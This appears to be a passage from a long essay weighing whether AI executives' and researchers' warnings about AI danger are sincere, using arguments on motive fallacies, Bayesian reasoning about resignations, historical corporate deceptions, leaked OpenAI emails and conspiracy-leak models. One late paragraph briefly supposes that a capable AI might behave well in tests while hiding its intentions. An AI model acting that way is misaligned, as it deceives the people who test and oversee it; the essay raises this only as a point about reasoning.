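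A statement is evidence against its own claim only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is false. Some car dealers may behave this way, if good cars sell without praise and the dealer saves his praise for bad ones. An accuser could argue that AI companies give frightening warnings because their products are too weak to sell without them. That would be a good reason to doubt the danger more, but it needs evidence that companies warn more when their products disappoint. In 2026 the warnings increased after the attack on Hugging Face, which does not suggest weak products.

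### When a motive is worth mentioning

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies find that their factories' pollution is within the law. The result suits them, but the studies may still be sound.

In 1941, the writer C. S. Lewis complained about a similar habit, which is to assume a belief is wrong and explain why someone holds it. He imagined a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. The way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check the sum, and it makes sense to ask what led him astray only if the sum is wrong. Lewis called the habit "Bulverism" after an invented boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father correctly insist that two sides of a triangle are together longer than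 the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." People who say that men fear AI because they are men, a claim that Scott Alexander accused Steven Pinker of promoting, argue the same way as Bulver's mother.

Philosophers who study everyday arguments are more tolerant of talk about motives. In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) discuss Wilma, who argues that reports about acid rain exaggerate the problem. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's point is useful, especially if Wilma had not disclosed this. She must now show that her view rests on more than her interests. But they say it must be possible for her to do so, for instance by citing an independent agency's investigation, and Bob must then listen.

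They also noticed that Wilma can be criticized whatever she says. If she plays down acid rain, she is protecting her company. If she calls it a serious problem, she is a hypocrite, because she helps run a company that causes it. They call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after the scholar who pointed it out. The head of an AI company is in the same position. Amodei's critics call his warnings marketing and ask why he keeps building the thing he fears, but if he had been reassuring, they could have said he was protecting his sales. An accusation that critics could make whatever a person said doesn't help us judge whether the person's claim is true.

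Some attacks leave the speaker no way to answer, as when a journalist tells a politician that no member of his party can ever judge an issue objectively. In *Poisoning the Well*, Walton (2006) treats this as a tactic for silencing an opponent. Calling everyone who worries about AI a member of a doomer cult has the same effect, as does calling everyone who doesn't worry an industry shill.

Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, defends people who mention motives. In 2005 he saw a climate scientist point out on a slide that most critics of climate predictions had backers with much to lose from a change in policy. Hitchcock suggested to him afterwards that such a remark is a warning to examine the critics' arguments very carefully, and the scientist agreed. Treating bias as proof that someone is wrong would be a mistake, but Hitchcock thinks that people who allege bias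 in real disputes rarely mean that.

He may be too generous about the dispute over AI, in which people often say "they are selling something" and "it's a hoax" together. Even when a speaker makes only the first claim, listeners can infer the second. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that a listener's biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even when the listener recognises that it is irrelevant.

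Whether a motive is relevant depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Scientific American's *Character Attacks*, which explains Walton's views, gives the example of Eliot Spitzer, a governor who hired a prostitute after campaigning against corruption. That is a fair reason to doubt that he can govern, but not to doubt his arithmetic. Likewise, Anthropic's share sale is a good reason not to let the company write the rules for its own industry, given the risk of regulatory capture, but it has very little to do with whether people can control a machine that is smarter than they are.

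### When listeners can examine the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains why motives should matter less once a speaker has given reasons. In its example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks, and a listener sensibly believes the geologist. Both speakers then present full technical cases, which turn out to be equally good, and the listener checks the references. If the listener knows enough to follow the arguments, fame now gives the geologist only a slight advantage.

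Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. In the same way, a true claim tends to have good arguments behind it, and the arguments convince experts. A listener who knows the whole argument has little to learn from the fact that an expert accepts it. In symbols, where the upright bar means "given":

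P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

A speaker's motive shouldn't matter either if the argument is complete, because motive affects how much we trust the speaker's word, and a complete argument doesn't depend on that. But complete arguments are rare. Yudkowsky admits that experts know about counterevidence a beginner would miss, and that judging a step in an argument can take thirty years of experience. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the arguments people publish are often a small part of what convinced them. A speaker with an interest in the conclusion may also leave out whatever counts against it, and a listener can't detect the omission by checking what the speaker did say.

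In his essay, Amodei relies partly on the attack on Hugging Face, which is public knowledge, so his shares in Anthropic are irrelevant to whether it happened. His forecast that AI agents could soon take over the internet depends on his judgement, and perhaps on results that only Anthropic has seen, so readers have more reason to consider what he might gain from making it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the same reasoning to AI companies on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an answer headed *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they accept that asking whether talk of danger raises money can tell us a little about how far to trust chief executives. But they argue that the danger is equally real or unreal whether or not talking about it pays. Both men work for an institute that depends on donations from people who fear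 AI, and both have a book to sell, so they benefit when readers stop asking about motives, though by their own reasoning that doesn't make them wrong.

### The case for studying motives anyway

Most people can't follow a technical argument about AI, and the writer Benjamin Hoffman has defended them for looking at motives instead. He was responding to a dispute between Scott Alexander and Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the harm algorithms do. O'Neil had sorted people who predict the future of technology into four types and described their backgrounds and interests. One type, she wrote, consisted mostly of young or middle-aged white men who had never been oppressed. Alexander complained that she never gave a reason to expect one future over another.

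Hoffman agreed that the arguments matter, but he thought O'Neil's distrust was reasonable. He suggested that, in most people's experience, someone who makes an abstract argument is more likely to be gathering allies than describing the world. A clever arguer can make almost anything sound convincing, so a listener who takes arguments at face value is easy to exploit. He gave the example of OpenAI, which announced itself as a response to the danger of AI, even though, in his view, practically every credible argument about that danger showed that its mission was a mistake. Anyone who had used those arguments to predict how people worried about AI would act would have been badly wrong.

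A speaker's motive can be a strong reason for caution. In an hour, a reader can't settle whether alignment methods will work on a superintelligence, but can find out who pays the person who says they won't. Knowing this helps the reader decide whom to rely on and what to check.

A speaker's motive can't justify the conclusion that the danger is a hoax. If an engineer who would earn a fee for repairing a bridge says it is unsafe, and the owner who collects its tolls says it is safe, a driver who distrusts them both still doesn't know whether the bridge will hold. Similarly, people who distrust everyone with a stake in AI still don't know whether it is dangerous, and not knowing is no reason to feel safe.

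Hoffman found it sad that people who distrust all arguments can't learn from good ones. He thought people who deserve trust should prove it with signals that are hard to fake.

### What a resignation is worth

A sacrifice, such as giving up pay, is evidence that a person believes what they say, because they would be less likely to make it if they didn't. The larger that difference in likelihood, the stronger the evidence. Nobody has measured the real figures, so those in the following example are only illustrative.

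A researcher says that AI is a serious risk, and a listener thinks it equally likely that she means it and that she doesn't. Suppose that sincere researchers resign in protest 5% of the time and insincere ones 0.5% of the time. She resigns. The likelihood ratio is 5 ÷ 0.5, or 10, and the listener multiplies the old odds by it:

1:1 × 10 = 10:1

The chance that she is sincere has risen from 50% to 10/11, or 91%.

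Staying in the job is much weaker evidence than resigning. If 95% of sincere researchers stay and 99.5% of insincere ones do, her staying would have lowered the chance that she was sincere only to 49%. Cal Newport, who argued that companies which believe their own warnings should stop work at once, would presumably expect more than 5% of sincere researchers to resign. If 80% did, staying would lower the chance of sincerity to 17%. His disagreement with people like Evan Hubinger, who warns of extinction and still works at Anthropic, is therefore partly about whether a frightened person would resign.

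The listener also wants to know whether AI is dangerous. Suppose the other evidence supports a 10% chance that the risk is serious, which is odds of 1:9, and that sincere worry is twice as likely if the risk is serious as it is if it isn't. Even if the listener becomes certain that the researcher is sincere, the odds rise only to 2:9:

1:9 × 2 = 2:9, or 2/11, which is 18%

A resignation is stronger evidence that a speaker is sincere than sincerity is that the claim is true, because honest people are often wrong. They can overlook a real danger as easily as they can spread a false alarm. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transport worker, plainly believed that the world would end on 21 May, and he spent $140,000 of his savings on advertisements to warn New Yorkers.

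The next table combines the two calculations. If the researcher is insincere, her words give the listener no evidence, and the chance of serious risk stays at 10%. If she is sincere, the chance rises to 18%. The last column averages these two figures, weighted by how likely she is to be sincere.

| How often insincere researchers resign | Chance that one who resigns is sincere | Chance that the risk is serious |
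|---|---|---|
| 5%, as often as sincere ones | 50% | 14% |
| 2.5% | 67% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 91% | 17% |
| 0.05% | 99% | 18% |

In the top row, the resignation gives no evidence, and the 14% figure comes entirely from what she said. A resignation that an insincere person would almost never imitate adds four percentage points. No sacrifice could take the listener past 18%, because that limit depends on how well sincere researchers judge the danger. If sincere researchers were ten times as likely to worry about a serious risk as about a false one, being certain that she was sincere would raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 53%. To decide whether the ratio is two or ten, the listener has to study the researchers' evidence and record. A second resignation would add less than the first if both people got their opinion from the same source.

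### What Coxon and Kokotajlo gave up

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). With a share sale approaching, someone who cared only about money would probably have waited until November to resign. The options would have been worth the same to him whether or not AI is dangerous, provided he lived to spend the money. His timing is good evidence that he wasn't trying to get rich from fear of AI.

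Daniel Kokotajlo's choice was harder. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and departing employees who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. His were worth about $1.7 million, which by his account was at least 85% of his family's wealth. He refused. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, so he didn't lose the money. This only slightly weakens his refusal as evidence of what he believed, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

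Both men also got something in return. Coxon became famous overnight, and Kokotajlo became well known as an author of *AI 2027*. Former employees who criticise the leading labs can expect interviews, invitations and job offers from safety groups. If insincere people could expect these rewards too, more of them would resign, and each resignation would be weaker evidence of sincerity. In the example, if fame made insincere researchers resign five times as often, the chance that someone who resigned was sincere would fall from 91% to 67%.

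A reward can motivate people only if they expect it. Coxon arranged some of the first reposts, so he hoped for an audience, but someone with a new account could hardly count on 100 million readers. A job at a safety group is easier to foresee. Still, it would tempt a person who cared only about money only if it were worth more than the shares, and few nonprofit salaries could match equity in Anthropic.

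Peer approval is a different kind of reward, and Coxon gained some when Hubinger publicly backed him. That approval matters most to someone who already respects people who fear AI, and such a person probably shares the fear. So the hope of approval is a poor reason to think Coxon was pretending, though it is a better reason to wonder whether he would have noticed if he and his colleagues were wrong.

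Coxon's sincerity also supports some of his statements more than others. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He worked at two of the companies in the race, so if he is honest, he is probably right about much of what he saw there, including the fear he says his colleagues expressed in private. Nobody has such experience of superintelligence, so a listener can accept nearly everything he reports about Anthropic and still be unsure about his prediction that AI could kill everyone.

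### The same discount for people who reassure

Jensen Huang's reassurances deserve the same discount as Amodei's warnings, because a limit on the pace of AI development would probably reduce Nvidia's chip sales. A listener who put the risk at 10% and then gave neither man's statements any weight would still put it at 10%. Someone who concluded that AI must be dangerous because Huang profits from it and says it isn't would be making the motive argument in reverse.

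Yann LeCun also has a financial interest. His company is developing an alternative to the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so it benefits when investors believe that language models won't lead to superintelligence. But LeCun held that view before he founded the company, and he seems to have founded it partly because of that view. Many safety researchers can give the same defence, since they worried about AI before anyone paid them to, and anyone who accepts it from them should accept it from LeCun. The defence is imperfect in both cases. LeCun already worked for Facebook when he began to dismiss fears of an AI takeover, and some safety researchers already spent time among people who worried about AI when they began to worry themselves.

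LeCun also gives reasons that other scientists can examine. Huang mostly offers his word, so his interest matters more.

If we believe a knowledgeable person is sincerely calm, that should count as much as another person's sincere worry. Suppose sincere calm is twice as likely if the risk is not serious. A listener who started at 10% (odds of 1:9) would then drop to about 5% (1:18). If the listener heard one sincere expert on each side and thought them equally good judges, the estimate would return to 10%.

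Critics of AI have interests too. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of professors and students who disagree with one another about AI, argued in 2026 that writers, artists and academics have good reason to fear for their income and status, and that this makes them accept weak arguments against the technology. People who supply such arguments earn attention and prestige, often by presenting information that is accurate but incomplete. The group quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compared asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. But taxi drivers also know a lot about their trade, so the comparison also gives a reason to listen to the critics.

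Kumar and colleagues avoid the mistake in the last step of the motive argument. They admit that finding a motive does not refute anyone, and they answer the critics' arguments about accuracy, energy use and copyright one at a time. They also doubt that the heads of AI companies are lying, and think they have more likely come to believe their own hype.

If that is right, money can bias people's beliefs without making them dishonest. An executive who profits from believing that AI will soon be immensely powerful may believe it sincerely, and so may an investor who profits from believing that AI is safe. A costly act such as Kokotajlo's is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it doesn't rule out this kind of error, because people who have talked themselves into a belief will also make sacrifices for it.

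## What real deceptions leave behind, and what the AI record shows

A resignation is evidence about the person who resigns, but not much about the executives who stay. To find out whether powerful people believed what they told the public, investigators have usually had to learn what those people knew or wrote in private.

### Three deceptions and how they came out

By 1953, studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. That February Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the research for his employer and concluded that it tended to confirm the link. In December the heads of the leading cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. Three weeks later the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that they believed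 their products were not injurious to health and promised to pay for research.

In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that the company was in the business of selling an addictive drug. In April 1994 the company's head and six other tobacco executives told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine in San Francisco. Lawsuits by American states then forced the industry to hand over millions more pages. In 2006, in *United States v. Philip Morris*, Judge Gladys Kessler drew on these papers in a ruling of more than 1,600 pages. She found that the companies had conspired for half a century to deceive the public about smoking, and an appeals court upheld her main findings in 2009.

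The oil company Exxon also knew more than its leaders admitted. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes collected the global warming projections that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003, and found that between 63% and 83% were accurate. The projections averaged about 0.2°C of warming per decade, close to what happened. Yet in 1997 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than 20 years earlier.

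This case is less clear-cut than tobacco. Exxon's scientists published some of their work in journals, and Exxon denies misleading anyone. In 2019 a New York judge cleared it of deceiving investors, though that case was about how it had accounted for the future cost of climate rules. Still, Raymond's speech contradicted what his own scientists had been predicting for two decades.

The third case is a manufactured alarm, which is what people accuse the AI companies of creating. On 10 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl called Nayirah told a group of members of the US Congress that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and leave them on the cold floor to die. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story several times before the United States went to war.

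In January 1992 the journalist John MacArthur revealed that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington. Hill & Knowlton, the firm that had advised the cigarette makers, had helped prepare her appearance. Its client, Citizens for a Free Kuwait, sounded like a group of private citizens, but nearly all its money came from the Kuwaiti government. After the war, doctors in Kuwait told reporters and human rights investigators that they knew of no such killings. Nayirah later told investigators hired by Kuwait that she had visited the hospital only briefly and had seen one baby outside an incubator for a moment. Iraq did invade Kuwait and commit many crimes there, but this story was false.

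### Which way the gap runs

In each case somebody knew one thing in private and told the public another. That gap is a better sign of deception than profit or planning, because honest people also make money and hire publicists. Judges and journalists can also check for it if they can get evidence of what the person knew in private.

The direction of the gap matters too. The cigarette makers and Exxon's chief executive were calmer in public than their own experts were in private, whereas Nayirah was more alarming in public than her experience justified. To show that AI companies manufacture fear, an accuser needs a gap like Nayirah's, such as an executive who warns of extinction on television and laughs about it with colleagues. An executive who is more frightened at work than on television may well be deceiving the public, but the deception would be to hide fear, as a cigarette company would.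 Comparing AI companies to the tobacco industry, as AlgorithmWatch did, therefore implies that the companies are playing the danger down.

Private statements also vary in quality as evidence. A diary is good evidence because its author has nobody to impress, and a message to colleagues is fairly good. A letter to a potential funder is not much better than a press release, even if it stays secret for years.

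### The worry is older than the companies

The fear of AI existed before there were AI products to sell, which counts against the claim that AI executives invented it to sell them. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, described a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

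Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. He wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, and only later decided that it would probably be deadly unless somebody first worked out how to make it safe. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed a badly designed superintelligence among the ways humanity could end. Shane Legg wrote about the danger of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind.

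In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, the researcher Katja Grace recalls staying with people who worried about AI in 2009, when about twenty of them lived in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. She was not yet convinced, and she argued with them a lot. By 2014 she had joined MIRI, where most people thought the danger was at least ten years away and debated whether that made it pointless to start work. OpenAI was not founded until 2015, or Anthropic until 2021.

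Dario Amodei's worry also came before his company. As Alexander points out, he took part in a long discussion of MIRI's strategy on 27 October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. MIRI published the 62-page transcript. In a July 2017 podcast interview, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said he mainly worked on safety, in a two-person team with Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and he hoped they could be made to cooperate. His September 2026 essay on slowing AI down makes much the same proposal. Since this record begins 13 years before Anthropic's share sale, he is unlikely to have invented the fear for the sale.

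Sam Altman's early warnings may have been sincere, but they are weaker evidence because he soon had a use for the idea. By May 2015, three months after his blog post on the threat from superhuman AI, he was trying to start an AI laboratory.

This history disproves the claim that AI companies invented the fear, but they could still be exploiting it, as one reader pointed out in a comment under Grace's article. Another reader added that people who think AI will be enormously important are more likely to found AI companies, so we should expect founders to have worried early. Such a founder could believe in the danger and still talk about it more when it helps to raise money.

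### What the founders wrote in private

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, later sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. He accused them of betraying the charity he had helped fund. The dispute made public an unusual number of private documents from OpenAI's early years.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, so he said it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The email is consistent with sincere fear. But Musk was already famous for fearing AI, and Altman wanted his support, so a cynical fundraiser might have written the same thing.

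In a more revealing email from January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk, Altman and Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He worried that if OpenAI published everything, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could use the research to build an unsafe system. He added that sharing was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied, "Yup."

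OpenAI had launched a few weeks earlier with a public promise to share its research, but its founders were hiding a plan to share less. In private, Sutskever gave fear of dangerous AI as the reason, and he had no need to fake it for colleagues who already had the same fear.

By September 2017 the founders were fighting over who would run a for-profit version of OpenAI. Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk by email that Musk's terms could give him absolute control over a human-level AI and let him become a dictator. He also asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him and how it related to his political goals. People don't usually quarrel like this over a technology they think is impossible. But the emails are better evidence that the founders believed AI would be powerful than that they feared it, and they suggest that several of the founders wanted to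 be in charge.

The clearest private evidence of greed comes from Brockman's diary, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman wrote in September 2017 that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he wrote this days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In November, after he and Altman had again assured Musk of this, Brockman wrote that if they claimed to be committed to the nonprofit and then changed its structure three months later, the claim would have been a lie.

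The judge thought these notes could be read in several ways, one of which supported Musk's charge of fraud, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). At the trial in May, Brockman testified that he had never promised Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) reports that Musk's three days on the witness stand also cast some doubt on his own story.

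Brockman's notes are about money, Musk and the nonprofit. They are a good reason to be careful with OpenAI's promises about its structure, but they don't show that he or anyone else thought the danger of AI was made up. Brockman also fits poorly with the theory that greedy executives spread fear. He wrote more frankly than the other founders about becoming a billionaire, and he later helped fund Leading the Future, which fights AI regulation.

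In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It reports that in 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid a catastrophic arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body like NATO. As Hedley remembers it, in a passage that Alexander quotes, Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win. So in private, at least one senior person was trying to get the company to act on the danger, while at least one other was more interested in beating the competition.

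Farrow and Marantz also obtained memos that Sutskever and Amodei had compiled while they worked at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes a passage that describes the memos together as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" by Altman. Both men now run competing companies, but they compiled the memos before they had a competitor's reasons to attack him. If they are right about Altman, his public statements about AI, including the reassuring ones, deserve less trust.

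Leaks from Anthropic show ambition too. In March 2023 the company wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI's capabilities. A month later TechCrunch reported on a presentation in which Anthropic asked investors for billions of dollars to build a model ten times as capable as the best of the day. Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that he was not pleased about this, but that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. These leaks show that Anthropic was willing to make large compromises to raise money and get ahead of its rivals, but accusers have found no line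 in either of them in which Amodei doubts the danger.

Musk's lawyers had good reason to search OpenAI's files for an email in which Altman or Brockman mocked the fear of AI, because they argued that the founders had used a noble mission to get Musk's money. The entries from Brockman's diary that became famous were about money and control instead. This is useful evidence that the founders were not faking the fear in those years, though the lawyers chose what to present, and the judge had put the diary under seal.

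### What early belief cannot prove

Most of these documents date from 2015 to 2018, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell. They are good evidence of what people believed then. But the accusation is mostly about what the same people have said since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and very few of their private messages from that period are public.

A person can start out sincere and learn to exaggerate. A campaigner who once gave a 10% chance of disaster may notice that 25% gets more attention, and may not feel dishonest raising the estimate. Someone can also learn to understate. Altman's public warnings became milder as OpenAI needed more money, he turned against the licensing he had once proposed, and by September 2026 he was open to slowing down. He may have changed his mind each time, because AI was changing quickly. But his statements have followed his interests closely enough that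 his 2015 blog post is weak evidence of what he believes now.

Amodei has been more consistent. His main proposal in 2026 resembles the one he made in 2017, when it annoyed a more senior colleague and brought him no benefit. Private forecasts much lower than his public ones would still show that he was exaggerating. The best place to look would be Anthropic's internal messages from the weeks before his September essay, which a lawsuit over the share sale might one day make public.

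### When a theory has to keep growing

Someone who believes the deception claim can reply that clever conspirators would not leave such messages behind. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about when this kind of reply is reasonable.

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event by the secret actions of a fairly small group. Some theories that fit this definition are true, and his examples are Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly funded rebels in Nicaragua. He finds no feature that separates such cases in advance from the theories nobody should believe. Like bad theories, the true theory of Watergate contradicted the official story, alleged wicked aims, linked events that seemed unrelated and relied on details the official story left out.

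Keeley also doesn't fault conspiracy theories for being impossible to disprove. Physicists can assume that particles aren't trying to hide, but Richard Nixon's investigators had to expect false leads, and they would never have caught him if they had given up at the first piece of contrary evidence.

He objects that a false theory needs more and more people to be lying. His example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. Some people believed that agents of a federal bureau had known about the plan, failed to stop it and covered up their mistake. That requires only a few liars. But the FBI investigated and reported no such thing, so believers have to assume that the FBI joined the cover-up, and that the journalists who found nothing did too. Eventually they have to distrust nearly every institution that could have settled the question, which leaves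 them little reason to believe anything.

The deception claim grows in the same way. Suppose it begins with a handful of executives who warn about AI to raise the price of their shares. Then Kokotajlo and Coxon, who are both willing to lose valuable equity, repeat the warning. If they are also pretending, someone must be paying them more than the equity is worth, or promising to. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, would have to be pretending too. And people who gave warnings before 2010 would have to have been helping companies that did not yet exist. A theory that everyone who worries about AI is pretending has the weakness Keeley describes.

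A smaller theory might claim only that one executive privately expects AI to be safe but exaggerates the danger before a funding round. No scientist or former employee would have to know. Keeley's argument gives us no reason to accept or reject that theory.

M Dentith, a well-known defender of taking conspiracy theories seriously, thinks we should judge each theory on its evidence. *Some Conspiracy Theories* (Dentith, 2023) reports that most philosophers who work on the subject agree that such theories are not inherently wrong-headed. *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation* (Dentith, 2016) argues that people who call conspiracies unlikely reach that conclusion because of how they define the word. If we include every secret plan by a company or government, conspiracies are common. An AI company that privately drafted a lenient bill for its industry would count.

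Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, also thinks Keeley relies too much on the idea that somebody would have talked. We don't know how many people confess such secrets to a friend or lover who never passes them on. An editor may also decide that a story is too damaging to print. Many conspiracies need to stay secret only for a short time. For example, a company that frightened investors into buying its shares would not care much if a historian exposed it years later.

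Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, takes the other side, arguing that almost any event leaves many separate traces and that a complicated plot leaves too many for anyone to erase. Al-Qaeda tried to hide its preparations for the 11 September 2001 attacks, yet the CIA and FBI together had enough information to work out the plan, and failed partly because they did not share it. Boudry therefore thinks missing evidence counts against a theory if we would expect to have found some by now. He thinks it should count more heavily as time passes, and in countries where journalists are free and whistleblowers become famous.

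Boudry compares the worst conspiracy theories to black holes, because a person who falls in can't get out. These theories are self-sealing, meaning that believers count all contrary evidence as further proof. His recipe for making one is to claim that the plotters have hidden any missing evidence and planted any contrary evidence, and that anyone who objects is either working for them or too gullible to notice.

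Some people who allege deception treat opposite behaviors as evidence for it. They call an executive's warnings of extinction marketing and his optimism an attempt to soothe investors. If a researcher stays at the company, they say she can't really be afraid, and if she resigns, they call it a stunt. An accuser can make the claim testable by saying in advance what evidence would change their mind. For example, they could promise to drop the charge if a founder's diary came out in a court case and showed no disbelief in the risk.

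People who fear AI can make the same mistake. If a model misbehaves in a test, they may call it dangerous, and if it behaves well, they may suspect it of hiding its intentions. A capable system could do that, just as Nixon did hide things. But a person who treats good and bad behaviour as equally strong proof of danger has stopped learning from the tests. Assuming that every critic is paid by the industry similarly keeps a person from learning from criticism.

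### How long could insiders keep quiet?

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put numbers on the idea that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. If *N* people know the secret for *t* years, his formula for the chance of exposure, *L*, is

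L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all *N* people keep quiet for a year, so 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one of them talks that year. Multiplying by *t* and applying the exponential turns this yearly risk into the risk over the whole period.

Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed secrets. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency had known about it for six years, and that by then the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. These assumptions give about 4 leaks per million people per year. The estimate from the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, was almost the same. The estimate from a scandal over false evidence from the FBI's laboratory was 245 per million.

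Suppose a pretence began when Amodei spoke with MIRI 13 years ago, and 1,000 people knew about it. If each person had a 4 in a million chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one of them talked would be 0.4% a year, and the chance of exposure over 13 years would be about 5%. If 100,000 people knew, those chances would be 33% and about 99%.

| People who know the secret | Chance of exposure in 13 years at 4 leaks per million | Chance at 245 leaks per million |
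|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 40% | more than 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 99% | more than 99.9% |

The formula itself has a small flaw, because it treats a yearly probability as a rate, which caps expected leaks at one a year. Using the exact chance that everyone stays silent for 13 years, (1 − p)^(13N), changes every result by less than one percentage point at 4 leaks per million and by less than two at 245 per million.

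Readers found a more embarrassing mistake within days. Grimes had also modelled secrets whose keepers gradually die, and in his graphs the chance that such a secret had already come out rose and then fell. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a reader called nmrqip compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes had applied a formula for a constant risk to a risk that changes. His *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the multiplication by *t* with an integral, which adds up the risk year by year as the group shrinks. The calculations above assume a group of constant size, so the correction does not affect them.

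The estimates of *p* are a bigger problem. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes had only three cases and guessed how many people were involved in each. Perhaps only a few hundred people or fewer knew about PRISM, in which case each of them was far more likely to talk than Grimes estimated, and secrets are harder to keep. On the other hand, Grimes could study only secrets that had come out. If many others never do, secrets are easier to keep than his figures suggest. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

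Hagen adds that Grimes counted only 25 years of the Tuskegee study, starting when doctors had penicillin and withheld it, although the men had been deceived for 40 years, since 1932. With 40 years, Grimes's method gives a rate of 2.6 in a million, and the chance of exposure for 100,000 people over 13 years falls from 99% to 95%. Hagen also doubts that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, described the agency's surveillance in 2006, and two of the agency's own employees also raised the alarm. Not much happened until Snowden produced documents.

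Grimes was aware of some of these weaknesses, and he deliberately used the lowest rate he had found. He used it again, with the corrected formula, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021). But the table shows that the choice of rate can change the result completely. With 1,000 insiders, exposure is unlikely at his lowest rate and nearly certain at his highest. The model is useful only at the extremes. It gives strong reason to doubt that every worried AI researcher in the world is pretending, but no reason to doubt that ten executives could be.

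### What people say when they leave

AI insiders often talk to reporters, and what they reveal is more informative than how often they talk. In the past few years they have given them contracts, memos, investor presentations and a draft law.

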